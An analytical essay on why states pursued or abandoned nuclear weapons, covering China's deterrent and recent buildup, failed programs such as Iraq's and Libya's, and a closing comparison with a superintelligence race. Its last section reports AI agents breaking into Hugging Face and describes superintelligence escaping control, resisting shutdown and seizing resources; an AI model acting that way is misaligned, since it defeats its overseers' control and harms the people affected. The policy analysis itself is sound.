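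Mao had expected nuclear weapons to protect China much sooner. According to Richard Nixon's memoirs, Mao told the French writer André Malraux that once he had six atomic bombs, nobody could bomb his cities. A border conflict with the Soviet Union tested that belief in 1969, when China had about 50 warheads and the Soviet Union had more than 10,000.

On 2 March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed river island. Moscow responded by offering talks while hinting at a nuclear strike, especially on China's nuclear plants (Gerson 2010, *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*). Beijing dismissed the threats at first. On 27 August, the director of the CIA told reporters that Soviet officials had been asking foreign governments how they would react to such an attack. China agreed to negotiate a few weeks later. In October, its leaders became convinced that the talks were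 cover for a surprise attack. Mao and others left Beijing, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history.

Much less is known about Soviet plans than about Chinese fears, so the Soviet threats may have been a bluff, but they succeeded in getting China to negotiate. Mao had wanted the bomb so that other states could not bully China, but five years after the first test it did not yet provide that protection. Gerson finds that Chinese leaders had so little confidence in their bombs that they relied mainly on China's manpower and readiness for a long conventional war.

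It is unclear when China could first count on being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Fravel and Medeiros thought that by 2010 it arguably could do so against any nuclear adversary. But Wu's *Living with Uncertainty* (2020) modeled a Soviet first strike in 1984 and American first strikes in 2000 and 2010, and found that Chinese retaliation was far from assured in each case. Wu concludes that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low.

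Nobody attacked China in those years, but this is weak evidence that a doubtful deterrent works, since the United States had also decided against an attack in 1964, when China had no bomb. The value of finishing second was therefore modest at first, though probably high in the end, and China had to pay for its force many years before it could rely on it.

### Assured retaliation as China's policy

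Fravel and Medeiros try to explain why China accepted this vulnerability for three decades. Their first reason is that Mao and Deng Xiaoping, who led China from the late 1970s, thought nuclear weapons were militarily useful only for deterring nuclear attack and resisting nuclear coercion. Both believed that a few weapons able to survive an attack would be enough.

A few months after China's first test, Mao told the American journalist Edgar Snow that China did not want many bombs and that "to have a few is just fine." In 1978 Deng told Chile's foreign minister that China would stop developing nuclear weapons once it could strike back. He told Canada's prime minister in 1983 that any superpower trying to destroy China would "suffer some retaliation." But neither Mao nor Deng seems to have worked out how many bombs had to survive an attack, or how much damage they had to do.

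Fravel and Medeiros distinguish this policy from the American and Soviet goal of assured destruction, which required far more weapons. They also distinguish it from minimum deterrence, the view that a state should threaten the least damage that will prevent an attack, with as few weapons as possible. Chinese military texts describe plans to retaliate against a range of military and civilian targets in order to shock the enemy into ending the war.

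The second reason is that China's armed forces had little ability to question the policy or improve on it. The Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval that Mao began in 1966, brought military research almost to a halt. The missile force did not set up a research office at its headquarters until 1978, and it produced its first systematic study of nuclear operations only in the mid-1980s. Secrecy kept specialists from exchanging ideas, and officers could not challenge Mao's or Deng's views.

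Wu gives another reason in a talk summarized in the Belfer Center's *Merits of Uncertainty*. He argues that China's leaders trusted in the worldwide taboo against using nuclear weapons and cared more about political control of their weapons than about making them survivable. Keeping warheads apart from missiles, for example, makes an unauthorized launch less likely but slows retaliation.

### Did the American lead keep China's force small?

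Discouragement may still have kept China's arsenal small, even if it did not affect the decision to build one. Chinese leaders may have concluded they would never match tens of thousands of warheads and settled for a few. Deng came close to saying so in 1975, when he told missile-industry officials, "We are unable to do too much, but to have it is useful." A poor state also has reason to present an unavoidable limit as a principle, and Deng made several of his best-known remarks about restraint to foreign visitors.

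Fravel and Medeiros reject a lack of resources as the main explanation for China's small arsenal. China had enough fissile material for a larger one, and it could have built many more of the missiles it had already developed. Defense took between 14 and 26 percent of government spending from 1967 to 1982. China also developed a neutron bomb, a low-yield weapon well suited to stopping Soviet tanks, but never deployed it. The spending figures are the weakest part of this argument, since a share that high might mean the budget was already stretched.

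China's behavior after it became richer is better evidence. Between 1995 and 2005 its economy grew very fast, and the United States cut its stockpile by nearly a quarter. If the American lead had been holding China back, China's stockpile should have started to grow. Instead, China spent heavily on conventional forces, and its warhead count barely changed.

Doctrine therefore seems to be the best explanation for the small number of warheads, but it does not explain why they were so vulnerable, since leaders who wanted to be sure of retaliating had good reason to protect them better. Technical problems and politics explain the vulnerability more convincingly. Discouragement may have made the doctrine easier to accept in the poorer decades, but there is little sign that it was decisive.

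American analysts expected China to build a larger arsenal than it did. Keesing thought China would need at least 100 or so missiles able to reach the United States and would eventually want as many as the superpowers had. In the late 1990s it had about 20 such missiles. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, projected that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994, over three times the number in the table for 1995.

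### China's recent expansion

China is now enlarging its once small force. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it has about 620 warheads. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives the same figure for January 2026, up from about 600 a year earlier. The two estimates share authors, so they are not independent. The Pentagon's estimates rose from the low 200s in 2020 to the low 600s in 2024.

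China has also built about 350 new missile silos, most of them in three desert fields, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that it now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. It is unclear how many are ready to use. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 of the new silos, but Kristensen and colleagues have found no sign of widespread loading in commercial satellite images. Their total of 620 warheads includes many for missiles that China is still fielding. In early 2024, American intelligence reported that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not work properly.

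The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Kristensen and colleagues consider this possible and think China already has enough fissile material for roughly that many. But they point out that some earlier American projections were far too high. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, argues that the Pentagon's estimates have more often been too low. He quotes the general then commanding American nuclear forces, who said in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate." Both criticisms can be right, because the overestimates date from the 1980s and 1990s. Even 1,500 warheads, which the Pentagon once projected for 2035, would be less than half the current American stockpile.

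Specialists who emphasized China's restraint did not expect growth on this scale. In 2015 the Belfer Center's *Why China Won't Abandon Its Nuclear Strategy of Assured Retaliation* forecast only a modest expansion, and the stockpile has since more than doubled. But the longer article behind that forecast, Cunningham and Fravel's *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015), identified a likely cause, warning that American missile defenses and accurate conventional weapons could threaten China's ability to retaliate and create strong pressure to expand. If a state expects fewer of its weapons to survive an attack and get past missile defenses, it needs more of them to keep the same deterrent.

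Some of what China has built fits that explanation. The silo fields are out of range of American conventional cruise missiles. China also still keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, which would be odd for a state preparing to strike first. Kristensen and Korda think it has deployed at most 34.

Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* summarizes a different explanation from Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy. He thinks China's leaders began the buildup largely because they believed China's apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness. Their broader aim, in his view, is to undermine American confidence in "overall dominance." If he is right, they now care how their arsenal compares with the American one, and the simple deterrent model no longer describes them well. China's greater wealth makes this ambition easier to afford, but does not by itself explain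 the timing, because the economy had been growing fast for decades before the buildup began.

If China mainly wants to be sure of retaliating, its stockpile should level off once enough weapons can survive an attack and get past missile defenses. If it wants to change how Washington sees the balance of power, its buildup has no obvious stopping point. The Chinese government says it keeps only the minimum force its security requires, but has never said how large that is.

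## Frightened states that did not build a bomb

The Soviet and Chinese programs alone can't show whether fear keeps a follower going. People cite them as proof that fear overcomes discouragement because both countries got the bomb, and would still cite them if most frightened states had given up. Testing the claim also requires looking at frightened states that quit, failed or never began.

Nuclear programs that never began are the hardest to study, because a government too discouraged to consider a bomb leaves no laboratory or budget behind. Finland fought the Soviet Union twice between 1939 and 1944, and North Vietnam fought the United States for years, but neither had a bomb program. Lists of nuclear programs omit such states and so probably make persistence look more common than it was.

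### How many states tried

Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counted 31 countries that had at least explored a weapons program, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired weapons they could deliver. More than half of the launched programs succeeded, but just under a third of the countries that explored one got a bomb. These counts depend on judgment, and a notice of the paper from Bleek's other publisher gives 16 launched programs. Wellerstein, in *Proliferation, Nuclear*, lists eight states that had tested a weapon by 2006. The total is ten with Israel, which has never admitted having the bomb, and South Africa, which built a small arsenal and later dismantled it.

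In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs (2014) published detailed coding rules for a similar list of 31 programs in 27 states. They left out Indonesia, which announced in the mid-1960s that it wanted a bomb but apparently never considered investing in the technology. They kept Argentina, although they doubt that it wanted weapons, and date its program from the opening of a small plutonium plant in 1968.

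They counted a country as an adversary if the state saw it as a direct threat serious enough to justify nuclear weapons. To identify nuclear-armed allies, they looked at which side each nuclear power had taken in the latest crisis between the state and its adversary. If no crisis made this clear, they used defense treaties or evidence that the two governments had prepared to fight together. They measured power with a standard index that combines population, steel production, energy use, military spending and military personnel. Each state's figure is its score divided by its adversaries' score for the last three years of the program. The table shows 13 of their cases.

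| State | Program | Adversaries | Relative power | Nuclear-armed ally | Built a bomb? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1945–49 | United States | 0.55 | None | Yes |
| China | 1955–64 | United States, Taiwan | 0.50 | Soviet Union | Yes |
| North Korea | 1965–2006 | United States, South Korea | 0.45 | China | Yes |
| Iran | From 1984 | United States, Israel | 0.09 | None | Not by 2014 |
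| Iraq | 1972–91 | United States, Israel, Iran | 0.07 | None | No |
| Syria | From 2001 | United States, Israel | 0.03 | None | No |
| Libya | 1970–2003 | United States | 0.01 | None | No |
| South Korea | 1959–76 | North Korea | 1.65 | United States | No |
| Taiwan | 1967–77 | China | 0.05 | United States | No |
| Sweden | 1954–69 | Soviet Union | 0.02 | United States (informal) | No |
| Switzerland | 1946–69 | Soviet Union | 0.01 | None | No |
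| Britain | 1945–52 | Soviet Union | 0.34 | United States | Yes |
| France | 1946–60 | Soviet Union | 0.19 | United States, Britain | Yes |

The index overstates the power of large, poor countries. China's output in 1960 was about a fifth of America's, but the index gives it half the combined power of the United States and Taiwan. North Korea's score of 0.45 against the United States and South Korea looks like a mistake, because Iran, a larger and richer country, scores only 0.09 against the United States and Israel. The North Korean figure probably compares it with South Korea alone.

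Seven of the 27 states, listed first in the table, had the United States as an adversary. Three built a bomb, and the other four had not by 2014. All seven had reason to fear the leader, so something besides fear must explain why only some succeeded.

### Surviving until the bomb is ready

Debs and Monteiro (2016) argue in *Nuclear Politics* that a state needs both the willingness and the opportunity to build a bomb. It is willing if the bomb would add more to its security than the program costs, which requires a serious threat from which no ally reliably protects it. It has the opportunity if its adversaries would rather live with the bomb than attack the program. A strong army or a powerful ally helps deter an attack. Weak states without protection therefore have the most to gain from a bomb but are also the easiest to stop.

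The seven adversaries of the United States fit this argument well. The three that built a bomb had large armies facing American allies or forces, and two of them had a nuclear-armed ally. None of the other four had such an ally. Foreign aircraft bombed nuclear plants in three of those four (Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025), but none in the Soviet Union, China or North Korea.

The full list shows a similar pattern. Eight of the ten states that got the bomb, all but the United States and the Soviet Union, had a nuclear-armed ally under Monteiro and Debs's rules. Seven other states without such an ally ran programs against an identified adversary, and none had built a bomb by 2014. Six of the seven had less than a tenth of their adversaries' power.

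Iraq is an example of this weakness. Israel destroyed its main reactor in 1981, when most of the Iraqi army was fighting Iran and could not retaliate. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, responded by expanding the nuclear program and hiding it. Fear and money kept the program going for nearly two decades, but it had still produced no bomb by 1991, when Iraq lost a war over Kuwait and United Nations inspectors began dismantling it.

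Libya voluntarily gave up its program in December 2003. Muammar Gaddafi's government had bought enrichment equipment and a bomb design from a Pakistani smuggling network but was still far from a weapon. The United States had invaded Iraq that March, but Libya also wanted an end to economic sanctions, so it is hard to say how much fear influenced Gaddafi's decision. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. North Korean officials cited his fate as a reason to keep their own bombs, arguing in effect that the loser penalty also applies to states that quit the race.

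The danger of attack can be added to the deterrent model. Let V be the value of a finished deterrent, C the cost of the program, and q the chance of finishing it before an attack. Let A be the further harm of an attack that the state could have avoided by quitting. The state should continue if

q × V > C + (1 − q) × A,

which means that q must exceed (C + A)/(V + A). Suppose the deterrent is worth 90 and the program costs 30. If an attack would destroy only the program, a one-in-three chance of finishing is enough. If it would also do harm worth 100, perhaps by bringing down the government, the chance has to be at least 68 percent. A leader can therefore discourage a follower by being able to attack it, even when outspending it would not work.

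Robison found some statistical support for this danger in a cross-national study of weapons programs and armed conflict. The closer a state came to acquiring nuclear weapons, the greater its risk of being attacked, especially over territory, and the risk fell sharply once it had them. The pattern may arise partly because states work faster on a bomb when they already expect war.

North Korea was much poorer than Iraq or Libya, but it was better protected. It tested its first bomb in 2006, about a decade after a famine that killed hundreds of thousands of people. At the time of the test, the American economy was several hundred times the size of North Korea's. With a handicap that large, the single-winner contest would explain North Korea's program only if losing were several hundred times as bad as winning was good. The deterrent model does not require such an extreme assumption.

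President Bill Clinton came close to war over the North Korean program in 1994. But North Korean artillery could shell Seoul, and China had a treaty commitment to defend the North. The artillery protected the North Korean program much as the Red Army's position in Europe had protected Stalin's program.

Debs and Monteiro's theory fits the Soviet Union and China less neatly than it fits Iraq. It has to treat the Soviet Union as strong, although the index puts Soviet power at little more than half of America's. The Soviet threat to Western Europe justifies this, but a ratio of national power does not measure that threat. The coding also counts the Soviet Union as China's ally in 1964 because their treaty was still in force, but after the two countries split, the treaty protected China much less than the coding implies.

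### Stopped by a protector

Taiwan had about a twentieth of China's power, and Beijing claimed its territory. Monteiro and Debs attribute Taiwan's first nuclear program to China's 1964 nuclear test, which made Taiwan's leaders fear nuclear intimidation or attack. Taiwan sped up the work in the early 1970s, after the United Nations gave its seat to Beijing and President Nixon began improving relations with Mao. In 1974 the United States agreed to withdraw the nuclear weapons it had kept on the island. Taiwan's reasons for wanting a bomb were growing stronger, but it stopped the work in 1977 under American pressure.

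Taiwan tried again in 1987, after the United States had ended their defense treaty. It stopped the next year, when a senior official in the program defected to the United States and Washington insisted that Taiwan shut down a reactor. Even without the treaty, Taiwan still depended on American arms.

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, sought a bomb in the early 1970s after the United States withdrew one of its two divisions from his country. American officials warned him that he was endangering the alliance. In 1976 he gave up a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. South Korea was stronger than North Korea on the index, but the index leaves out the North's Chinese and Soviet allies. Without American protection, Park might have had to face them too.

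Both governments quit because they could have lost their protector by continuing. Neither seems to have quit because its enemy was too far ahead. A frightened state can avoid losing its protector by quitting, so the threat of that loss discourages it from building a bomb instead of pushing it to continue.

Debs and Monteiro argue that threats of abandonment work only on allies that would be in serious danger alone. With stronger allies, a protector has to offer more protection instead. Israel and Pakistan complicate this, because both scored low on the index and built bombs despite American pressure. Israel's score of 0.13 compares it with four Arab states together, and in June 1967 it defeated three of them in six days, so the index understated its strength. The protector also has to be willing to carry out its threat. Pakistan scored 0.18 against India, but in the 1980s the United States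 needed Pakistani help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan and was reluctant to punish it.

Khrushchev's withdrawal of Soviet help put similar pressure on Mao, but China's huge army made losing its protector less dangerous than it would have been for Taiwan.

### Sweden and three explanations

The political scientist Scott Sagan thinks scholars have relied too much on security to explain why states build the bomb. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, compares three explanations:

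- In the security model, states build a bomb to meet a foreign threat and give it up when the threat fades or an ally provides protection.
- In the domestic politics model, scientists, military officers or politicians promote a bomb because it serves their own interests.
- In the norms model, a state builds a bomb, or refuses one, because of what the choice expresses about its identity and modernity.

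Sweden's case could support any of these models. Sweden was officially neutral, but its airspace lay on the route that American and Soviet bombers would take in a war, and for a time it saw nuclear weapons as a possible deterrent. It also secretly prepared to receive Western help if the Soviet Union attacked, so under the security model, informal American protection can explain its restraint. But the ruling Social Democrats were divided over the bomb, and a nuclear program would have competed with the air force for money. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states promised not to build the bomb, also opened for signature in 1968, and Monteiro and Debs date the end of Sweden's program to 1969.

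They give the same final year for Sweden and Switzerland, although Switzerland had no formal or informal nuclear-armed ally by their rules. American protection therefore may not have been the main reason for Sweden's decision. But Switzerland was surrounded mostly by NATO members, which gave it some protection without an alliance. Both programs ended soon after the treaty opened for signature, which fits the norms model, but both states may have signed because they had already lost interest in a bomb.

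Sagan warns against working backward from a nuclear decision to find the threat that "must" have caused it. The Chinese case shows how easily this happens. His summary of the security explanation includes an American threat of nuclear attack at the end of the Korean War, but no credible evidence shows that Beijing received one in 1953. Monteiro and Debs run a similar risk because their rules identify adversaries partly from what historians have written about why each state wanted the bomb. It is therefore not very surprising that every state that built one counts as having faced a serious threat.

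India is Sagan's main example of domestic politics shaping nuclear decisions. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested a bomb two years later, but India did not start a crash program or consistently seek protection from a nuclear power. American intelligence thought India could have tested a bomb in the late 1960s. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed making weapons, partly because of the cost, while Homi Bhabha, the head of the atomic energy commission, lobbied for them. Shastri agreed to limited preparatory work, which Bhabha's successor then stopped.

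Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a test in 1974 after consulting a few advisers and scientists. Her defense minister learned of the decision only ten days before the test. India was in a recession, and she was very unpopular. Her support in polls rose by a third in the month after the test. Sagan acknowledges that there is no firm evidence of why she approved it. But India waited ten years after China's test, so fear of China alone cannot explain when India built its bomb.

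### Britain and France

Britain and France had no reason to fear American conquest, but they too built bombs. According to Monteiro and Debs, British leaders thought a Soviet invasion of their islands unlikely and worried more about Soviet coercion elsewhere. They considered a British bomb the most reliable deterrent. According to the security model, Britain and France also doubted American protection once the Soviet Union could strike American cities. This explanation fits France, which tested its first bomb in 1960, much better than Britain, which decided to build one in January 1947, before the first Soviet test.

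The British also wanted more independence from the United States. In 1946 Congress cut off most of the wartime exchange of nuclear information with them. That October the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, reportedly said that Britain needed a bomb with a Union Jack on it, because American officials had talked down to him and he did not want them to do the same to his successors. His complaint resembles Stalin's and Mao's resentment of American pressure, although Britain did not fear an American attack.

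Of the nine states that got the bomb after the United States, Monteiro and Debs list only the Soviet Union, China and North Korea as having the United States as an adversary. The other six wanted the bomb for other reasons and do not seem to have cared much that they could not be first. A follower that does not fear the leader can therefore still find it worthwhile to finish third or fourth, because it fears another state or wants independence or prestige.

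### Leaders and managers

The political scientist Jacques Hymans looks for the answer in the leaders. As Debs and Monteiro summarize his argument, some leaders define their nation against an outside enemy and feel both fear and pride toward it. Fear makes them see greater threats and act urgently, and pride makes a bomb attractive for its own sake. This describes Mao quite well, and it could explain why historians find it hard to separate his fear from his desire for status. Debs and Monteiro object that leaders form these views partly in response to their real enemies and allies. Mao's experience of American power in Korea supports their objection.

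Hymans has also argued that success depends on how well a government manages its scientists. He finds that states trying to build a bomb since 1970 have taken much longer than earlier ones. Poor management would help explain Iraq's long failure, and Nie Rongzhen's protection of his scientists would help explain China's success. But the Soviet program succeeded under Beria, so good management does not have to be gentle. Debs and Monteiro accept that bad management delays a program, raises its costs and gives enemies more time to attack, but they deny that it explains why a state decides to quit.

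Another political scientist, Etel Solingen, argues that governments whose power depends on foreign trade and investment avoid the bomb because it would isolate them, while governments that want to be self-sufficient are more likely to seek it. Her argument fits the export economies of Taiwan and South Korea and the closed ones of the Soviet Union, China and North Korea. But as Debs and Monteiro point out, Egypt, Iraq and Libya also had inward-looking governments and never built a bomb.

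### What statistics can add

Statistical studies have not settled which explanation is best. In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, Bell (2016) tested 31 variables that earlier studies had considered important causes. He checked whether each result held when other variables in the model changed, and whether a model built on part of the data could predict the rest. Only a minority explained the existing pattern well, and even fewer improved predictions.

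Only ten states have built a bomb, so Bell's list has about three possible causes for every success. The causes also tend to occur together. The three American adversaries that succeeded had large armies, authoritarian governments and inward-looking economies, and two had nuclear-armed allies. No statistical method can reliably separate the effects of so many overlapping conditions in so few cases. Debs and Monteiro's argument about strength and protection is persuasive mainly because detailed histories show governments worrying about retaliation before they decided whether to attack.

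### What Moscow and Beijing had besides fear

A serious threat probably mattered a great deal, since several countries that could have built a bomb but had little to fear did not build one. Canada took part in the Manhattan Project but never built its own bomb. Brazil explored nuclear technology for decades, but its navy minister from 1979 to 1984 said, "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats" (quoted in Debs and Monteiro). The Soviet Union and China did face serious threats, but they also had advantages that Iraq and Libya lacked.

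The Soviet Union and China had enough people to staff new industries while rebuilding or developing the rest of their economies, and enough territory to put plants far from any border. Their size helped, but it was not essential. Israel and North Korea are small and still built bombs, although Israel got its reactor from France and North Korea had Soviet help with its early research.

Conventional strength seems to have mattered more, because the United States could not assume that a strike on either country's nuclear plants would end there. Israel could be much more confident of that when it attacked Iraq in 1981.

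Secrecy also helped, especially for the Soviet Union, and China had an ally for much of its program. Narang (2016), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, distinguishes four ways of seeking a bomb: hedging, sprinting, hiding and sheltered pursuit, in which a powerful patron protects the program. China began with something close to sheltered pursuit and had to sprint after 1960, with a head start that a state without a patron would have lacked.

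The Soviet and Chinese governments could also force their people to endure hardship for the bomb, even during famines. North Korea's rulers had similar power. But so did Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi, who never built a bomb, while Britain and France built theirs under elected governments. The power to impose hardship probably matters most for a poor state, which has to take scarce engineers and materials from other urgent uses, but it cannot protect nuclear plants from attack.

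## What losing would mean in nuclear weapons and in AI

Officials and researchers often compare superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, with the atomic bomb. They look for lessons in the Manhattan Project, the American nuclear monopoly and Cold War deterrence, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues against racing to build such systems.

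Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history or strategy for lessons about how to control a new technology in its first years, manage rivalry between states, design treaties and international agencies, and regulate safety at home. Critics of the analogy object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies build it, and that it is harder to detect than a nuclear program. Hatz replies that many uses of the analogy do not require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology. Researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from failures such as the Baruch Plan, or cite proposals from the 1940s to show that governments once took bold ideas seriously.

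The claim that a frightened follower will keep racing is a prediction about how governments will behave, so it applies to AI only if winning, losing and finishing second would have roughly the same consequences as in the nuclear cases. For most uses of AI, they would not. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, compares AI to electricity rather than to a missile. A country that adopts electricity late still benefits from it, so it has little reason to give up because others are ahead. Superintelligence might be different, because some writers expect the first state that has it to dominate all the others.

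### Whether a late finisher gets anything

The Soviet Union was the second country to build nuclear weapons and China the fifth, and both gained a deterrent. A late finisher might gain much less from superintelligence if the leader already had a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* distinguishes AI that could give such an advantage from nuclear weapons, because nobody expects nuclear weapons to guarantee world domination.

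Such a lead could arise if AI sped up its own development. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a human and runs as 10,000 copies. Even if these copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The leader could then use its AI to invent new weapons.

A follower one year behind when this began would, a year later, be behind by the equivalent of ten years of progress. But it could then start the same process, so in calendar time it would still be only a year late. The lead would be decisive only if the leader used that year to disarm or cripple its rival. During its nuclear monopoly, the United States had too few bombs and knew too little about Soviet targets to do this, but a leader with superintelligence might not have those problems.

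The value of finishing second matters most to a follower with poor odds. Suppose that a program costs 60, winning is worth 100 and losing is worth −300, so that a winner is 400 better off than a loser. If finishing second brings no benefit, the follower needs at least a 15 percent chance of winning to justify the cost. If finishing second is worth 90, as the deterrent was in the earlier example, the program is worthwhile at any odds. A follower that fears defeat more will accept worse odds. If losing were worth −900, a 6 percent chance would be enough, but a follower that was very far behind might have an even smaller chance.

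In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that one side could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage. They think this might require AI many steps better than the rival's, and such a gap may be hard to open. Each further step could be harder for the leader, while the follower could catch up by copying or stealing the leader's models. Factories would also need time to turn new designs into weapons. But they accept that AI able to keep improving its own algorithms might produce a large lead.

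Even a large lead in AI might not be decisive against a nuclear power. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear deterrents could survive superintelligence. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear state, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of things would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test, so even a superintelligent planner could not be confident of success. The defender could also deploy decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and choose between plans by tossing a coin. If the attacker had a perfect missile shield, the defender could smuggle warheads into the attacker's country in advance.

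Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 percent of the American population and a tiny economy but is quite safe from invasion because it has nuclear weapons. By the same reasoning, China or the United States could fall far behind in AI and still be too dangerous to conquer.

Others think AI might overcome these obstacles. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest it could locate submarines, track mobile launchers or make missile defense work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that humans guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas guessing how humans could defeat them. Fearon objects that people can no longer discuss policy sensibly if they may credit AI with any ability that physics allows. But he admits he has no remedy for an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's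 leaders. His argument is most convincing for physical operations, which depend on hardware and testing however clever the planner is.

If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state that dropped out of the AI race would lose wealth and influence but probably not its independence. Stalin and Mao had no bomb to protect them when they started, so today's nuclear powers have less reason to begin a crash program out of fear. They would still have reason to develop AI at a pace they could afford, because it would be useful even if a rival had it first. If he is wrong, the race for superintelligence is much closer to a single-winner contest than the race for the bomb was. A distant follower would then be more likely to give up than the Soviet Union or China was, while a close one would have even more reason to keep going.

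### How visible the danger is

Stalin ordered a crash program only after Hiroshima, and no comparable event has shown what superintelligence could do. According to several works Hatz reviewed, governments do not agree about the risks of AI the way they did about those of the bomb after 1945. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it.

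Experts disagree too. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers whose combined estimate gave AI an even chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect this within a decade. But someone who expects AI this capable that soon can still doubt that it would let one country dominate the rest.

A government that doubts the danger sees only a small penalty for losing, so it has less reason to keep up with the leader. It also can't be sure, as Stalin could after Hiroshima, that the money would not be wasted. For both reasons, a weak effort is more likely than in the nuclear cases. But such a government would be holding back because it is unconvinced, not because it expects to lose.

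Uncertainty can also keep a follower in the race. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead. A state that does not know how far behind it is may not be discouraged. Leaders can also fear a technology before its power has been demonstrated. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders will act on what they believe about AI, right or wrong. President Donald Trump has already said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

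If fear does depend on a demonstration, it could come too late. Stalin still had time to build a bomb after Hiroshima. But if the first convincing evidence of superintelligence were an AI already improving itself rapidly, a government that had waited for proof might have little time to respond.

Two other contributors disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states have to guess at each other's progress, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that haste is itself dangerous, because it encourages companies and governments to neglect safety.

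### When winning could be a disaster

A government that builds an atomic bomb can ensure that people decide whether to use it. Superintelligence would act on its own, and its developers might no longer be able to constrain it, an outcome AI researchers call loss of control. If its goals differed from theirs, it could resist their attempts to switch it off and take resources that people need. Rendall and colleagues say that AI systems already break rules knowingly. Their evidence includes an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI, of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. How likely superintelligence is to escape control remains disputed.

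Manhattan Project scientists had one comparable worry, that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leading physicists, set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and the calculated risk was lower. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk of more than 10 percent if they thought the alternative was losing to a rival.

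Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing undermines itself. An AI able to defeat every army would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it. To gain such an advantage, the AI would probably have to improve very quickly, which would leave little time to develop safeguards. Even if the safeguards worked, the few people in charge of the AI might be able to seize power at home.

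How much this should discourage a government depends on what it expects its rival to do. Let r be the chance that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it. Suppose that winning and keeping control is worth 100, losing to the rival is worth −300, losing control is worth −3,000, and the outcome is 0 if nobody builds it. If the rival is certain to refrain, building is worthwhile only if

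(1 − r) × 100 > r × 3,000,

which means that r must be below about 3 percent. If the rival will build superintelligence anyway and faces the same risk, the catastrophe is equally likely whoever wins, so it cancels out of the comparison. The difference between winning and losing is then (1 − r) × 400. With a 10 percent risk of losing control, that is 360, only slightly less than with no risk at all.

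Katzke and Futerman give a similar example. In it, an American government believes there is a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. The government will build superintelligence if it considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think that states could avoid a race, because they see it as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to refrain as long as the other does. They start with the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing usually describe, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They then lower the payoff when both sides race, because of the added risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone, because winning may not bring a decisive advantage. The numbers in the table are illustrative. The last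 row shows how sure a state would have to be that its rival will refrain before it should refrain too.

| Payoff to a state | Prisoner's dilemma | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's adjusted version | Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both refrain | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| It races and its rival refrains | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| It refrains and its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
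| Confidence it needs in order to refrain | It always races | Complete certainty | More than 11% |

With the adjusted payoffs, a state should still race if it has any doubt about its rival, and it does equally well either way if it has none. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore also rely on deterrence and international agreements to make the rival less likely to race. Katzke and Futerman's more hopeful result depends on valuing joint restraint at five times the payoff for racing alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also argues that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium.

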